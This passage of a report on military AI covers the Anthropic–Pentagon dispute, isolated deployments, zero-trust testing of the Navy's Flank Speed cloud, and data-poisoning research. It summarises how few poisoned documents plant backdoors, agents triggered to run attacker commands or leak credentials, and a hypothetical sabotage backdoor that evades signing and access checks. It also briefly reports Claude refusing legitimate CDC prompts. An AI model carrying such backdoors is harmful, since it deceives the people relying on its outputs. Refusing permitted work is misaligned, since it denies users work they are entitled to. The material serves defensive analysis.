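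Claude became the leading model for military use. According to the California court, American intelligence and defence agencies began using it in 2024. The Pentagon added Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies' platforms in March 2025. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Sources disagree on whether Claude was the only model on the classified networks. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) called it the only AI platform allowed there. Defense One (2026) counted two large generative models, only one of them, Claude, a frontier model, so by either account the Pentagon had a single supplier for its best model.

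Most military users access commercial AI through GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. All three available models are cleared for impact level 5.

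By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that it had helped the 18th Airborne Corps write a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of nine to 12 months. Work like this is unclassified, but an intruder who could read a million users' questions would learn much about what their headquarters were planning.

The agreements for classified networks followed on 1 May 2026. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American policy, lists eight companies that agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" at impact levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The published scale stops at level 6, and level 7 appears to mean networks above Secret. Some of the companies make models and others mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the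 agreements do not provide eight competing models.

The Pentagon wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one. Fudan University points out that this also means a single company cannot easily enforce its own rules on use, because the customer can switch to another. According to press reports, Google's contract says that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but gives Google no power to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

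### Closed clouds in Europe and China

In Europe, the public record is mostly about the clouds on which models could run. BWI, which runs IT for the German armed forces, announced in May 2025 that it would buy an air-gapped version of Google's cloud. It planned two physically separate installations by the end of 2027. NATO's communications agency bought the same product in November 2025 for the alliance's analysis and training centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Google supplies the hardware and software, which run on the customer's site and never need to connect to Google. It also sells a version of Gemini for this cloud. The announcements described computing capacity and control over data, but gave no test results for any model.

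European buyers have a reason for isolation that the Pentagon does not, because their supplier is a foreign company subject to the laws and political pressures of another state. NATO took a similar precaution when it decided to host Maven itself.

Much less is publicly known about China. Its state secrets law bars people from connecting classified equipment to the internet without approved protection, so the Chinese armed forces presumably also run models inside closed networks. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned models by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download them and run them on a closed network without the company's help or knowledge. The tenders only indicate what the armed forces want to buy, and public evidence does not establish how Chinese units test, update or monitor the models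 they install.

### Can the maker see, change or stop the model?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell into dispute over a contract when Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon insisted that the contract permit "all lawful uses". On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. Much of the litigation has concerned free speech and fair procedure, but the parties also argued about what a developer can do to a model after delivering it.

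The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The California court quotes his warning that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Michael wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with backdoors. He also feared drift, meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a later declaration, he listed ways Anthropic could affect its models before delivery and, he maintained, after it.

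Anthropic replied that it had "no back door or remote kill switch". It said its staff could not log into a Pentagon system, see how the military used Claude, or change a model that was already running. It also said a deployed model was static, so it would not drift. The company acknowledged that it could influence Claude's operation before deployment, because it trains the model.

The evidence favours Anthropic on whether it could disable a running copy of Claude. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that nothing in the Pentagon's record explained how the company could technically do so during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it had no means of doing so. By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors, conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was arguing only that it did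 not trust the company.

The administrators of the company that runs the closed cloud, by contrast, can stop a model, because they have access to the control plane and the computers beneath it. A customer worried that someone could switch a model off remotely therefore has to ask who holds the administrator accounts and whether anyone can use them from outside the closed network.

A model can also fail its user without anyone intervening. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the California court saw no sign of malice or negligence. A refusal that comes from training would occur just as easily behind an air gap. Michael described a fear of this kind to Fortune (2026): "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened"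 in the next battle. Testing before deployment is the main protection, but it covers only the situations testers think to try.

The Pentagon's argument depends more on the next version of a model, and a second court sided with the government on this point. On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer on the kill switch, which was that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

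Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as covering deceptive and subversive acts, and thought a contractor's open insistence on its terms was neither. The California statute defines risk more narrowly, which is partly why the two courts could reach opposite results about the same company.

The majority's technical point is sound, but it applies to every supplier. Any company that trains a model can build an unwelcome refusal into the next version, whatever its contract says about lawful use. Anthropic made a related argument, that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet. The Pentagon's best reply is that its tests cannot find everything, so it has to judge the people who train the model as well as the model. That reason for care in choosing suppliers would also apply to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

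Lin set aside the first designation on 27 August. The second remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

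### What isolation protects

The strongest reason to run a model in a closed network is to protect the data it works on. A planner's prompts may reveal the forces available, the places under consideration and the staff's doubts. On an ordinary commercial service, those prompts would be stored on a company's computers, where hackers or employees could read them and a court could order the company to hand them over. In a closed network, they stay under the armed forces' control.

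Isolation protects the weights less completely. The copy on the isolated network is hard to steal, but the maker keeps another copy elsewhere, and a spy would probably go after whichever was easier to reach. Rivals can also imitate a model without taking its weights, by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. A White House memo of April 2026 accused groups based mainly in China of doing this on an industrial scale. An isolated network keeps such groups from questioning the military version, though they can still question the commercial one. Isolation helps most with a model that the armed forces have trained on their own secrets, because no copy of it exists outside the network.

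A local copy also keeps working if an enemy cuts the links to the maker's data centres or the maker's service fails. Headquarters still need a link to the servers that host the model on their own network, so a unit that loses its connection to SIPRNet also loses access to the model, unless it carries a smaller one.

Suppliers sometimes cut off military customers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Israel was using the company's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A supplier of an ordinary cloud service can withdraw it within days, whether or not the withdrawal is justified. Withdrawal takes longer to affect a customer on a closed network, because the supplier can refuse to send the next version but the customer can keep running the current one while it looks for a replacement.

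The Pentagon's treatment of Claude shows how valuable that time is. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week of President Trump's order, while the Pentagon, which said that the company endangered national security, gave itself six months. After the new model's weights are copied over, users still have to learn what it gets wrong. Scientific American wrote that people would be checking for Claude's mistakes "while the replacement model makes new ones". Experienced users with the most elaborate routines built around Claude would have the most to relearn.

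### What isolation costs

Models in closed networks tend to be older than those the public uses, but the Pentagon has published no figures on how far its classified versions lag. As a rough measure, Microsoft's installation of GPT-4 went live in the intelligence cloud in May 2024, nearly 14 months after the model's public release, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4o, within two weeks. GenAI.mil's users waited almost nine months for ChatGPT and Grok after officials promised them, though GenAI.mil is not air-gapped and negotiations may explain part of the wait. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing.

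Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 set a much shorter target, calling for the Pentagon to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Fielding models sooner gives officers better tools, whereas a slower schedule would keep them on models that their enemies may have surpassed. But faster fielding also gives testers less time with each model and lets the maker's training choices into the network more often. If the Pentagon meets the target, the influence over new versions that worried the appeals court will become a greater risk.

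Repairs are slower too. When someone discovers a prompt that gets round a commercial model's safeguards, the maker can often adjust a filter on its own servers the same day. In a closed network, the local operator has to learn of the problem first, then install a new filter or restrict what users can do. If the fault lies in the weights, only a new model will remove it completely. In the meantime, fewer outsiders can reach a closed system to exploit the flaw, but an authorised user can, and so can anyone who gets a malicious document into the material the model reads.

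The maker also loses the ability to detect misuse. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to abuse Claude. It could do this because it can monitor its commercial service, where safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the corresponding safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. Anthropic's rules for the military were purely contractual, and the company had no technical way to enforce them or to detect violations.

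The government, which is also the user, is therefore solely responsible for looking for misuse. This has the advantage that military investigators can see the mission and the secret documents, which a company's staff could not, but it works only if the logs are complete and someone independent of the users reads them. Fudan University recommends rules on which tasks must have their inputs and outputs logged, a register of changes to safety settings, and independent audits of AI use on classified networks. Without such records, an inspector would struggle to tell whether an officer had used Claude to summarise a report or to choose a target.

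## The 250-document experiment: poisoned models that arrive by approved routes

A commercial model can carry a hidden fault before anyone copies it onto a classified network. Its maker trains it largely on text from the public internet, where anyone, including an enemy, can publish. An enemy who poisons this data often wants to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

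In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows, at least for a simple backdoor. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a very large model would be an unrealistic amount of text. The team came from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in London.

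### Seventy-two models and one trigger

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights). They normally used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

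Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it. Anthropic said the team chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. They gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how much less predictable the trigger made the output. On their scale, a rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

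The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%.

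The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to particular work. Souly and colleagues taught two existing models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning may be the more practical route into a military model because the datasets are small, often come from outside contractors, and might include reports that an enemy helped to write.

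### How far the result reaches

Gibberish does little harm because an officer who received a page of it would notice, report a fault and use something else. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the same number of documents would produce more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards, at about 1/75 the size of a trillion-parameter model.

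The study also did not establish that a backdoor planted at the start survives the rest of a commercial model's training. In a side experiment, the team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger. When they continued training it on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Anthropic thought this was harder than writing enough of them, since an attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page would be included could make that page longer. But Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that goes into training sets.

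### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested both open points, harmful behaviour and survival, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model further, using only clean data, to act as an AI agent that types commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to fetch and run a program of the attacker's choice.

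The backdoor survived. When the trigger was text that occurred naturally in the user's request, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a strange string that the attacker had to place in material the agent read, the figure for the largest agent was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

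These results required far more than 250 poisoned documents, since a share of 0.1% came to about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, with about as much text in total as the 250 in the earlier study, the largest agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That was a single training run with the weaker kind of trigger. The 250-document figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to create a dangerous backdoor, though a rate of 1.4% could still matter for an agent that handles thousands of requests a day.

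Evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, they were. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After later training, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models ten to twenty times larger kept under 15%. The results may differ because a general bias shows up in everyday answers, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Neither study tested models close to the size of a frontier model.

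Pallakonda and colleagues used a different route, training a backdoor directly into agents whose weights are public. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the agents behaved correctly until the computer's date reached a chosen year, then sent out login details alongside their normal work on at least 99.6% of requests. Their visible answers never mentioned it. As with Stuxnet, this kind of trigger needs no message from outside, so it would work on a closed network.

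### How a poisoned model gets past both defences

Suppose an enemy has taught a model to leave missile launchers out of its summaries whenever a certain valley is mentioned. Every security check along the way would work correctly and still miss the backdoor. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a backdoor this subtle in a large model, and Hu and colleagues list behaviour that adapts to its surroundings as an open question.

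The maker tests the model and finds nothing wrong, because no tester asks about the valley. It then signs the file and delivers it. Staff at the classified network confirm that it is the file the maker sent, scan it for malicious code, run their own evaluation, approve it and carry it across the air gap, as the rules allow. The attacker doesn't have to steal certificates to sign the poisoned model, as Stuxnet's makers did for their files, because the model's maker has signed it.

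Months later, an officer asks for a summary of enemy positions in the valley. The policy engine allows the request because the officer has the right clearance and an up-to-date tablet, and the model's account has permission to read the reports. The summary omits the launchers. Zero trust controls who may read the reports, so it does not catch the omission.

Both defences would still limit some attacks. A model that tried to send passwords to an internet server would fail on a network with no route there, much as Agent.btz apparently failed to reach its master computer. Least privilege would stop a model that only summarises reports from changing a target list. Sabotage of the model's own answers is harder to prevent, because it needs no outside connection or extra permission.

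Finch, who works for the security vendor Everfox, argues in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network* that zero trust should cover data as well as users, so that nothing entering the network is trusted until gateways have checked it. The principle is sensible, but these checks are poorly suited to detecting poisoning. A gateway can strip hidden code from a document, but poisoned training text can be plain prose, and a backdoor in a finished model consists of ordinary numbers among billions of others.

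### Countermeasures

Provenance records list where a model's training data and weights came from and who changed them. After a bad source is discovered, investigators can use these records to find every model trained on it, but the records do not show which sources are poisoned. Hu and colleagues recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and screen the rest, but they warn that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. Complete records are more realistic for a few thousand military documents used in fine-tuning than for a large part of the internet.

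A digital signature lets the customer check that a file came from the named maker and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The mathematics behind signatures is reliable, so the check would reveal whether a courier or cloud administrator had swapped the weights. It would not detect a fault that was already there when the maker signed the file.

Testing for triggers is difficult because there are so many possible words, dates and combinations to try. Backdoored models can also pass standard safety tests, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out.

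*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a specialised method that can help investigators decide where to look for a backdoor. The paper tests it on a model that another team had backdoored with the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. The method put phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of suspicious text, though none of them set off the backdoor. A customer that cannot examine a commercial model's weights may have to leave such work to the maker.

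An operator can also ask models from several makers the same question and investigate when they disagree. The Pentagon's agreements with several suppliers make this possible. It would work best against poison that reached only one company, such as a corrupted fine-tuning set. It would work less well against poisoned web pages, since several makers may collect the same pages and train the same backdoor into their models. Models without backdoors also disagree often, so staff would have to investigate many false alarms. There appear to be no public tests of how well such comparisons would catch a backdoor in a command system.

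The remaining measure is to limit the actions a model's output can cause. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because the agent eventually has to issue a command that another program can block, whatever the trigger is. They suggest isolated computing environments, least privilege, lists of permitted actions and human confirmation for risky ones. Monitoring the agent's calls to other software caught Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor, as did probing the model and auditing its weights. However, Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) note in *SilentCall* that several commercial and open-source filters failed to stop the leak in an earlier experiment with a similar attack.

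Limits on action work best when bad actions look different from good ones. A command to contact an unknown server stands out, but a recommendation to strike the wrong building looks like any other recommendation. To catch the error, someone has to compare the recommendation with the original images, which takes time. At the pace the Pentagon reported for its campaign against Iran, staff would have had to check about 340 targets a day.

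### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress addressed these risks in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, enacted on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the defence secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI systems. The policy must cover tampering with models, malicious code in model files, prompt injection, data leaks and supply-chain attacks. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A report to Congress on current practices and gaps was due by 31 August.

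AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework for contractors that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon, and it names data poisoning among the risks. The framework covers a system's weights, source code, training data and evaluation software. For the most capable systems, the strictest rules should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon must then write the requirements into its contracts.

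The section leaves much room for delay. It sets a date for a progress update, also 16 June, but none for the framework. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this requirement with the declaration that "speed wins" in Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, and expect Congress will have to press for a rigorous assessment.

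The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a ban on AI from DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. The ban removes suppliers that an enemy government could order to plant a backdoor, but an American model may have been trained on poisoned pages from anywhere. The act also directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage, and requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess its models. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the team has until June 2027 to finish its assessment method and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year do not count as major, although a small planning cell may use a model for very consequential work.

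### Progress since the act

Neither the policy nor the August report appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon met those deadlines. Congress wanted the contractor rules in section 1513 to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which contractors demonstrate their security. But on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, due to start in November, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that officials were still going through the industry's comments in September.

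The Pentagon has gone further in regulating its own software. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that an instruction in force since 8 September requires teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The instruction treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a human to approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. It combines a provenance record with a limit on a model's output, but it applies only to code, not to the summaries and target lists that models produce for commanders.

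Training has begun to change too. The act gave the Pentagon a year to add AI to its cybersecurity training, and in November an official, Mark Gorak, said AI would become a requirement for every cybersecurity role. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said the department was short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. Searching models for backdoors would take staff time away from other work.

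In October, Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require the largest AI contractors to disclose more to the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that it would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, and any sabotage of the data or models. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. Because companies can report only the poisoning they discover, one that does not know its training data contains 250 bad documents would have nothing to report.

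## The Navy's Flank Speed cloud: zero trust built and tested

Hu and colleagues recommend containing a poisoned model, which requires access controls throughout the network it runs on. The Pentagon has told all its organisations to build such controls by September 2027. Its zero-trust programme turns Rose and colleagues' general tenets into 152 specific activities. By 2024 the Navy's office cloud, Flank Speed, had met all but one of them in a test that included simulated attacks.

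### What the programme requires

Congress ordered the programme in the fiscal 2022 defence policy law, which covers classified networks, weapon systems and operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment such as a base's power and water supply). The Pentagon set up a zero-trust office in January 2022 and published its strategy that October. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025), the office's policies apply to NIPRNet and SIPRNet, while the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for zero trust on the Top Secret network. A command system that draws on all three networks therefore has to satisfy both offices.

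The strategy groups the activities under seven pillars, or areas of work. Ninety-one activities make up the "target" level, the minimum that every organisation must reach by the end of fiscal 2027 (30 September 2027). The other 61 make up the "advanced" level, due by fiscal 2032. The Defense Department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) publishes the full list. The table gives one activity from each pillar.

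| Pillar | Example activity | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| User | Periodic authentication | Checking a user's identity several times in a session, depending on how critical the data is |
| Device | Deny device by default | Blocking every device that the organisation does not manage |
| Applications and workloads | Approved binaries and code | Recording the components of each program and where they came from |
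| Data | Manual data tagging | Labelling data so that software can enforce rules on who may use it |
| Network and environment | Separate control, management and data planes | Keeping the traffic that configures the network apart from ordinary data |
| Automation and orchestration | Implement playbooks | Writing responses in advance that start automatically after an alert |
| Visibility and analytics | User and device baselines | Recording normal behaviour so that analysts can spot departures from it |

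Many activities depend on earlier ones. For example, an organisation has to list its users before it can switch their privileges on and off automatically. Starting with inventories makes sense for the department because in 2008 it could not count the computers on its classified network.

Some activities use AI in the defences themselves, for example to update security settings automatically or to help decide who gets access. A poisoned model there could let an intruder in, so it would need at least as much testing as the models that officers use. The DoD CIO groups the activities into 45 capabilities, none of which covers checking whether a model's answers are true.

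### Operational technology, weapons and Strategy 2.0

The Pentagon wrote the 152 activities for ordinary information technology. In November 2025 it published a separate list for operational technology, with 84 outcomes at the target level and 21 at the advanced level, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). The requirements differ because a false alarm has different consequences. A policy engine that wrongly blocks a laptop delays one person, but one that wrongly blocks a pump controller could cause what Randy Resnick of the zero-trust office called "a denial of service on yourself" by cutting off a base's water.

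In *Zero Trust Sprint Update*, Resnick (2025) gave "notional" deadlines for operational technology of fiscal 2030 for the target level and 2033 for the advanced level. Perez, in *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*, found no deadline in the guidance itself.

Zero trust is even harder to apply to weapons. The zero-trust office's director told the inspector general's auditors that continuous authentication could delay a weapon's operation, such as the release of a munition, and cause a mission to fail. In response to the audit, the acting chief information officer promised policies for operational technology by December 2025 and for infrastructure and weapon systems by December 2026. The operational technology policy came out on time.

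Resnick's office planned to cover weapons in a new edition of the strategy, Strategy 2.0. According to MeriTalk, in September 2025 he expected to release it by December or January. That December, he expected to release it around March 2026. It appeared to be still unpublished in early December 2026, so its treatment of weapons is known only from Resnick's description. Weapons would have target and advanced levels, as other systems do, but with different numbers of outcomes, and officials were still working on the deadlines. On 3 December, Bernstein (2026) reported in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that defence leaders were working to secure old hardware.

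This delay affects command systems because some of Maven's applications connect to weapons. An order could pass every zero-trust check on the network and then reach a weapon for which the Pentagon has published no zero-trust requirements. Weapons have other security rules, but those rules may not require treating the network that sends the order as already compromised, as zero trust does.

### How the Navy built Flank Speed

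Flank Speed is the Navy's version of Microsoft 365 and Azure, Microsoft's office software and cloud. The Navy launched it in 2021, when much of its staff was working from home because of the pandemic. It holds unclassified data at impact level 5. PEO Digital, the Navy office that designed it, counted more than 560,000 users worldwide in 2024.

The Navy built Flank Speed from scratch instead of upgrading its existing system. Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, said that starting afresh let the designers work zero trust into every part. The decision also meant abandoning Cloud 42, another cloud that the Navy had been moving people to. Scott St. Pierre, an official, recalled in GovCIO Media & Research's *How the Navy is Scaling Zero Trust With Flank Speed* (2025) that the Navy "literally dropped" it.

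Before Flank Speed, Navy staff working remotely used a virtual private network, an encrypted connection into an organisation's network that often gives users broad access once it is open. Flank Speed instead gives users only the access they need (least privilege), checks their identity repeatedly, and divides the network into small segments so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach another.

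St. Pierre said that most clouds are built with zero trust in mind, so the Navy can adopt what the providers have built. This saves a great deal of work but makes the Navy's security depend heavily on Microsoft's. The Navy divides its own share of the work between several organisations. Turner (2024), in *Department of the Navy's Flank Speed service sets new standard*, wrote that PEO Digital and the Fleet Cyber Command developed the service together, and that one other command operates it and another defends it.

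### The two tests

The Pentagon's zero-trust office sponsored two purple-team assessments of Flank Speed. The first, in the summer of 2023, measured the service against the 91 target activities. The second, in the spring of 2024, covered all 152 activities and took two months of preparation and a month of testing.

The second test involved the Navy organisations responsible for Flank Speed, the research organisation MITRE, two Army organisations (the Threat Systems Management Office and the DEVCOM Analysis Center) and Microsoft. They combined simulated attacks with demonstrations of the service. They also examined newer parts of Flank Speed, including its tools for managing users' devices and the equipment that extends the cloud to distant sites.

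Flank Speed met all 91 target activities three years before the deadline, and 60 of the 61 advanced ones. Resnick said the result showed that zero trust works "very effectively" against the latest attacks.

The Navy does not appear to have published Flank Speed's score in the first test or what it failed. It also has not named the one activity that Flank Speed did not achieve in the second test. That activity seems to have remained unachieved, since GovCIO Media & Research still gave the total as 151 of 152 in December 2025, more than a year and a half after the test.

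How much the missing activity matters depends on which one it is. The advanced level includes extending biometric login to every remaining service, which a system could probably do without for a while. It also includes automatically approving or refusing requests for administrators' powers, where a weakness could help an intruder much more. The Navy may have a good reason for silence, because naming an unrepaired weakness would tell enemies where to look, but that reason doesn't apply to faults from 2023 that it has since repaired.

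### How a purple-team assessment runs

The Navy has not published a detailed test plan, but the 346th Cyberspace Test and Evaluation Squadron's *Zero Trust Cybersecurity Assessment*, a leaflet for units that want a test, describes how the Air Force runs the same kind of assessment.

The squadron assigns people to four groups. An offensive team imitates the methods of known enemies. A defensive team evaluates the system and its defenders. The system defenders watch the security tools and respond to attacks as they would on a normal day. A neutral white team sets the rules and makes sure the test meets its objectives.

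The teams first identify the unit's most important assets and choose attacks that a real enemy might use against them. The offensive team then carries out the attacks while the others try to detect and stop them, and all the teams stay in constant contact. When they find a weakness, they fix it together and immediately run the same attack again.

Suppose a unit wants to test the server that holds its planning files. The teams agree that the attackers will start with a stolen password and a laptop that the unit does not manage. The attackers try to log in, and the system correctly blocks the laptop, but the defenders receive no alert because the gateway is set to store its records without forwarding them. The defenders change the setting and the attackers try again. This time the alert arrives, confirming that the repair works.

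An ordinary test might have only noted the missing alert in a report, for someone to deal with later. The squadron argues that a security test should do more than detect problems, and says its method can cut the time between discovery and a proven fix from weeks to hours.

Repeating the attack shows only that the repair stops that attack. Another attacker might use a different password, a stolen laptop that the unit does manage, or a route that nobody thought of during planning. The squadron also prefers at least 120 days' notice, which gives a unit time to fix weaknesses before the test. The Pentagon uses independent red teams for less predictable attacks.

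### What Flank Speed's score is worth

Flank Speed's result is better evidence than most claims of compliance because testers, some from outside the Navy, attacked the service. It also answers the practical doubt about whether zero trust's many checks can work for hundreds of thousands of people at once. Louis Koplin, then the acting head of PEO Digital, said the assessment showed that zero trust could improve convenience and security together, though his office published no figures on convenience.

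The result is harder to apply to a command system because Flank Speed handles everyday office work on the unclassified network, without Maven's live sensor feeds or links to weapons. Staff officers also write plans and reports in office software, so the two overlap somewhat. But a test of Flank Speed gives little information about how well the policy engine would handle hundreds of machine-to-machine connections that nobody can pause during a battle.

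The Navy also had the advantage of a new system. Older applications may not work with the tools that control administrators' privileges, and some older devices cannot hold the digital certificates that prove their identity. Under the DoD CIO's list, organisations should phase out such devices or move them to areas with minimal access, which is reasonable for an office printer but much less so for a ship's radar.

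Microsoft's part in the test suited a method built on rapid repair, because its engineers know the product and can correct its faults. Tamanu Lowkie, a member of the Navy's team, credited the success to "being able to test with your partners" (quoted in Microsoft, 2025). But Microsoft sells the product and gains from a high score, and the zero-trust office that sponsored the test also needed a success to show other organisations. The Army's testers provided some independence, though it is unclear from the public account whether they were free to attack through Microsoft's own staff and systems, as a foreign intelligence service would be.

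Completing the target activities also doesn't guarantee that a system can resist an enemy. All 91 count equally towards the score, although they vary greatly in importance. One requires organisations to block unmanaged devices, which would stop many intruders. Another includes setting up a team to manage vulnerabilities, which is useful but does not by itself stop intruders. A month of attacks can hardly show whether that team will still be doing its job in three years.

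The wording of the activities also leaves room for judgement. In a later revision, apparently from 2025, the DoD CIO acknowledged that the original list had been unclear about who was responsible for what, and that readers had asked what each activity was meant to accomplish. The revision described the desired end state for each target activity. Flank Speed's testers worked from the earlier list, so they must have had to settle some of these questions themselves.

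The Navy hasn't published how many attacks the team tried, how many succeeded at first, how far the attackers got or how long the defenders took to notice them. These figures would be more informative than the score. The Navy also hasn't reported how many activities Flank Speed met only after repairs during the test. A service that stopped every attack at the first attempt and one that initially failed to stop half of them, then fixed the faults, could both finish with 151. The first would probably do better against an attack that nobody had rehearsed.

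The score also dates from 2024. Since then, administrators have changed settings and added software, and attackers have gained much better AI tools. Bernstein (2026) reports in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* that experts described zero trust as a moving target after the reported breach of an Air Force cloud.

### The rest of the Pentagon

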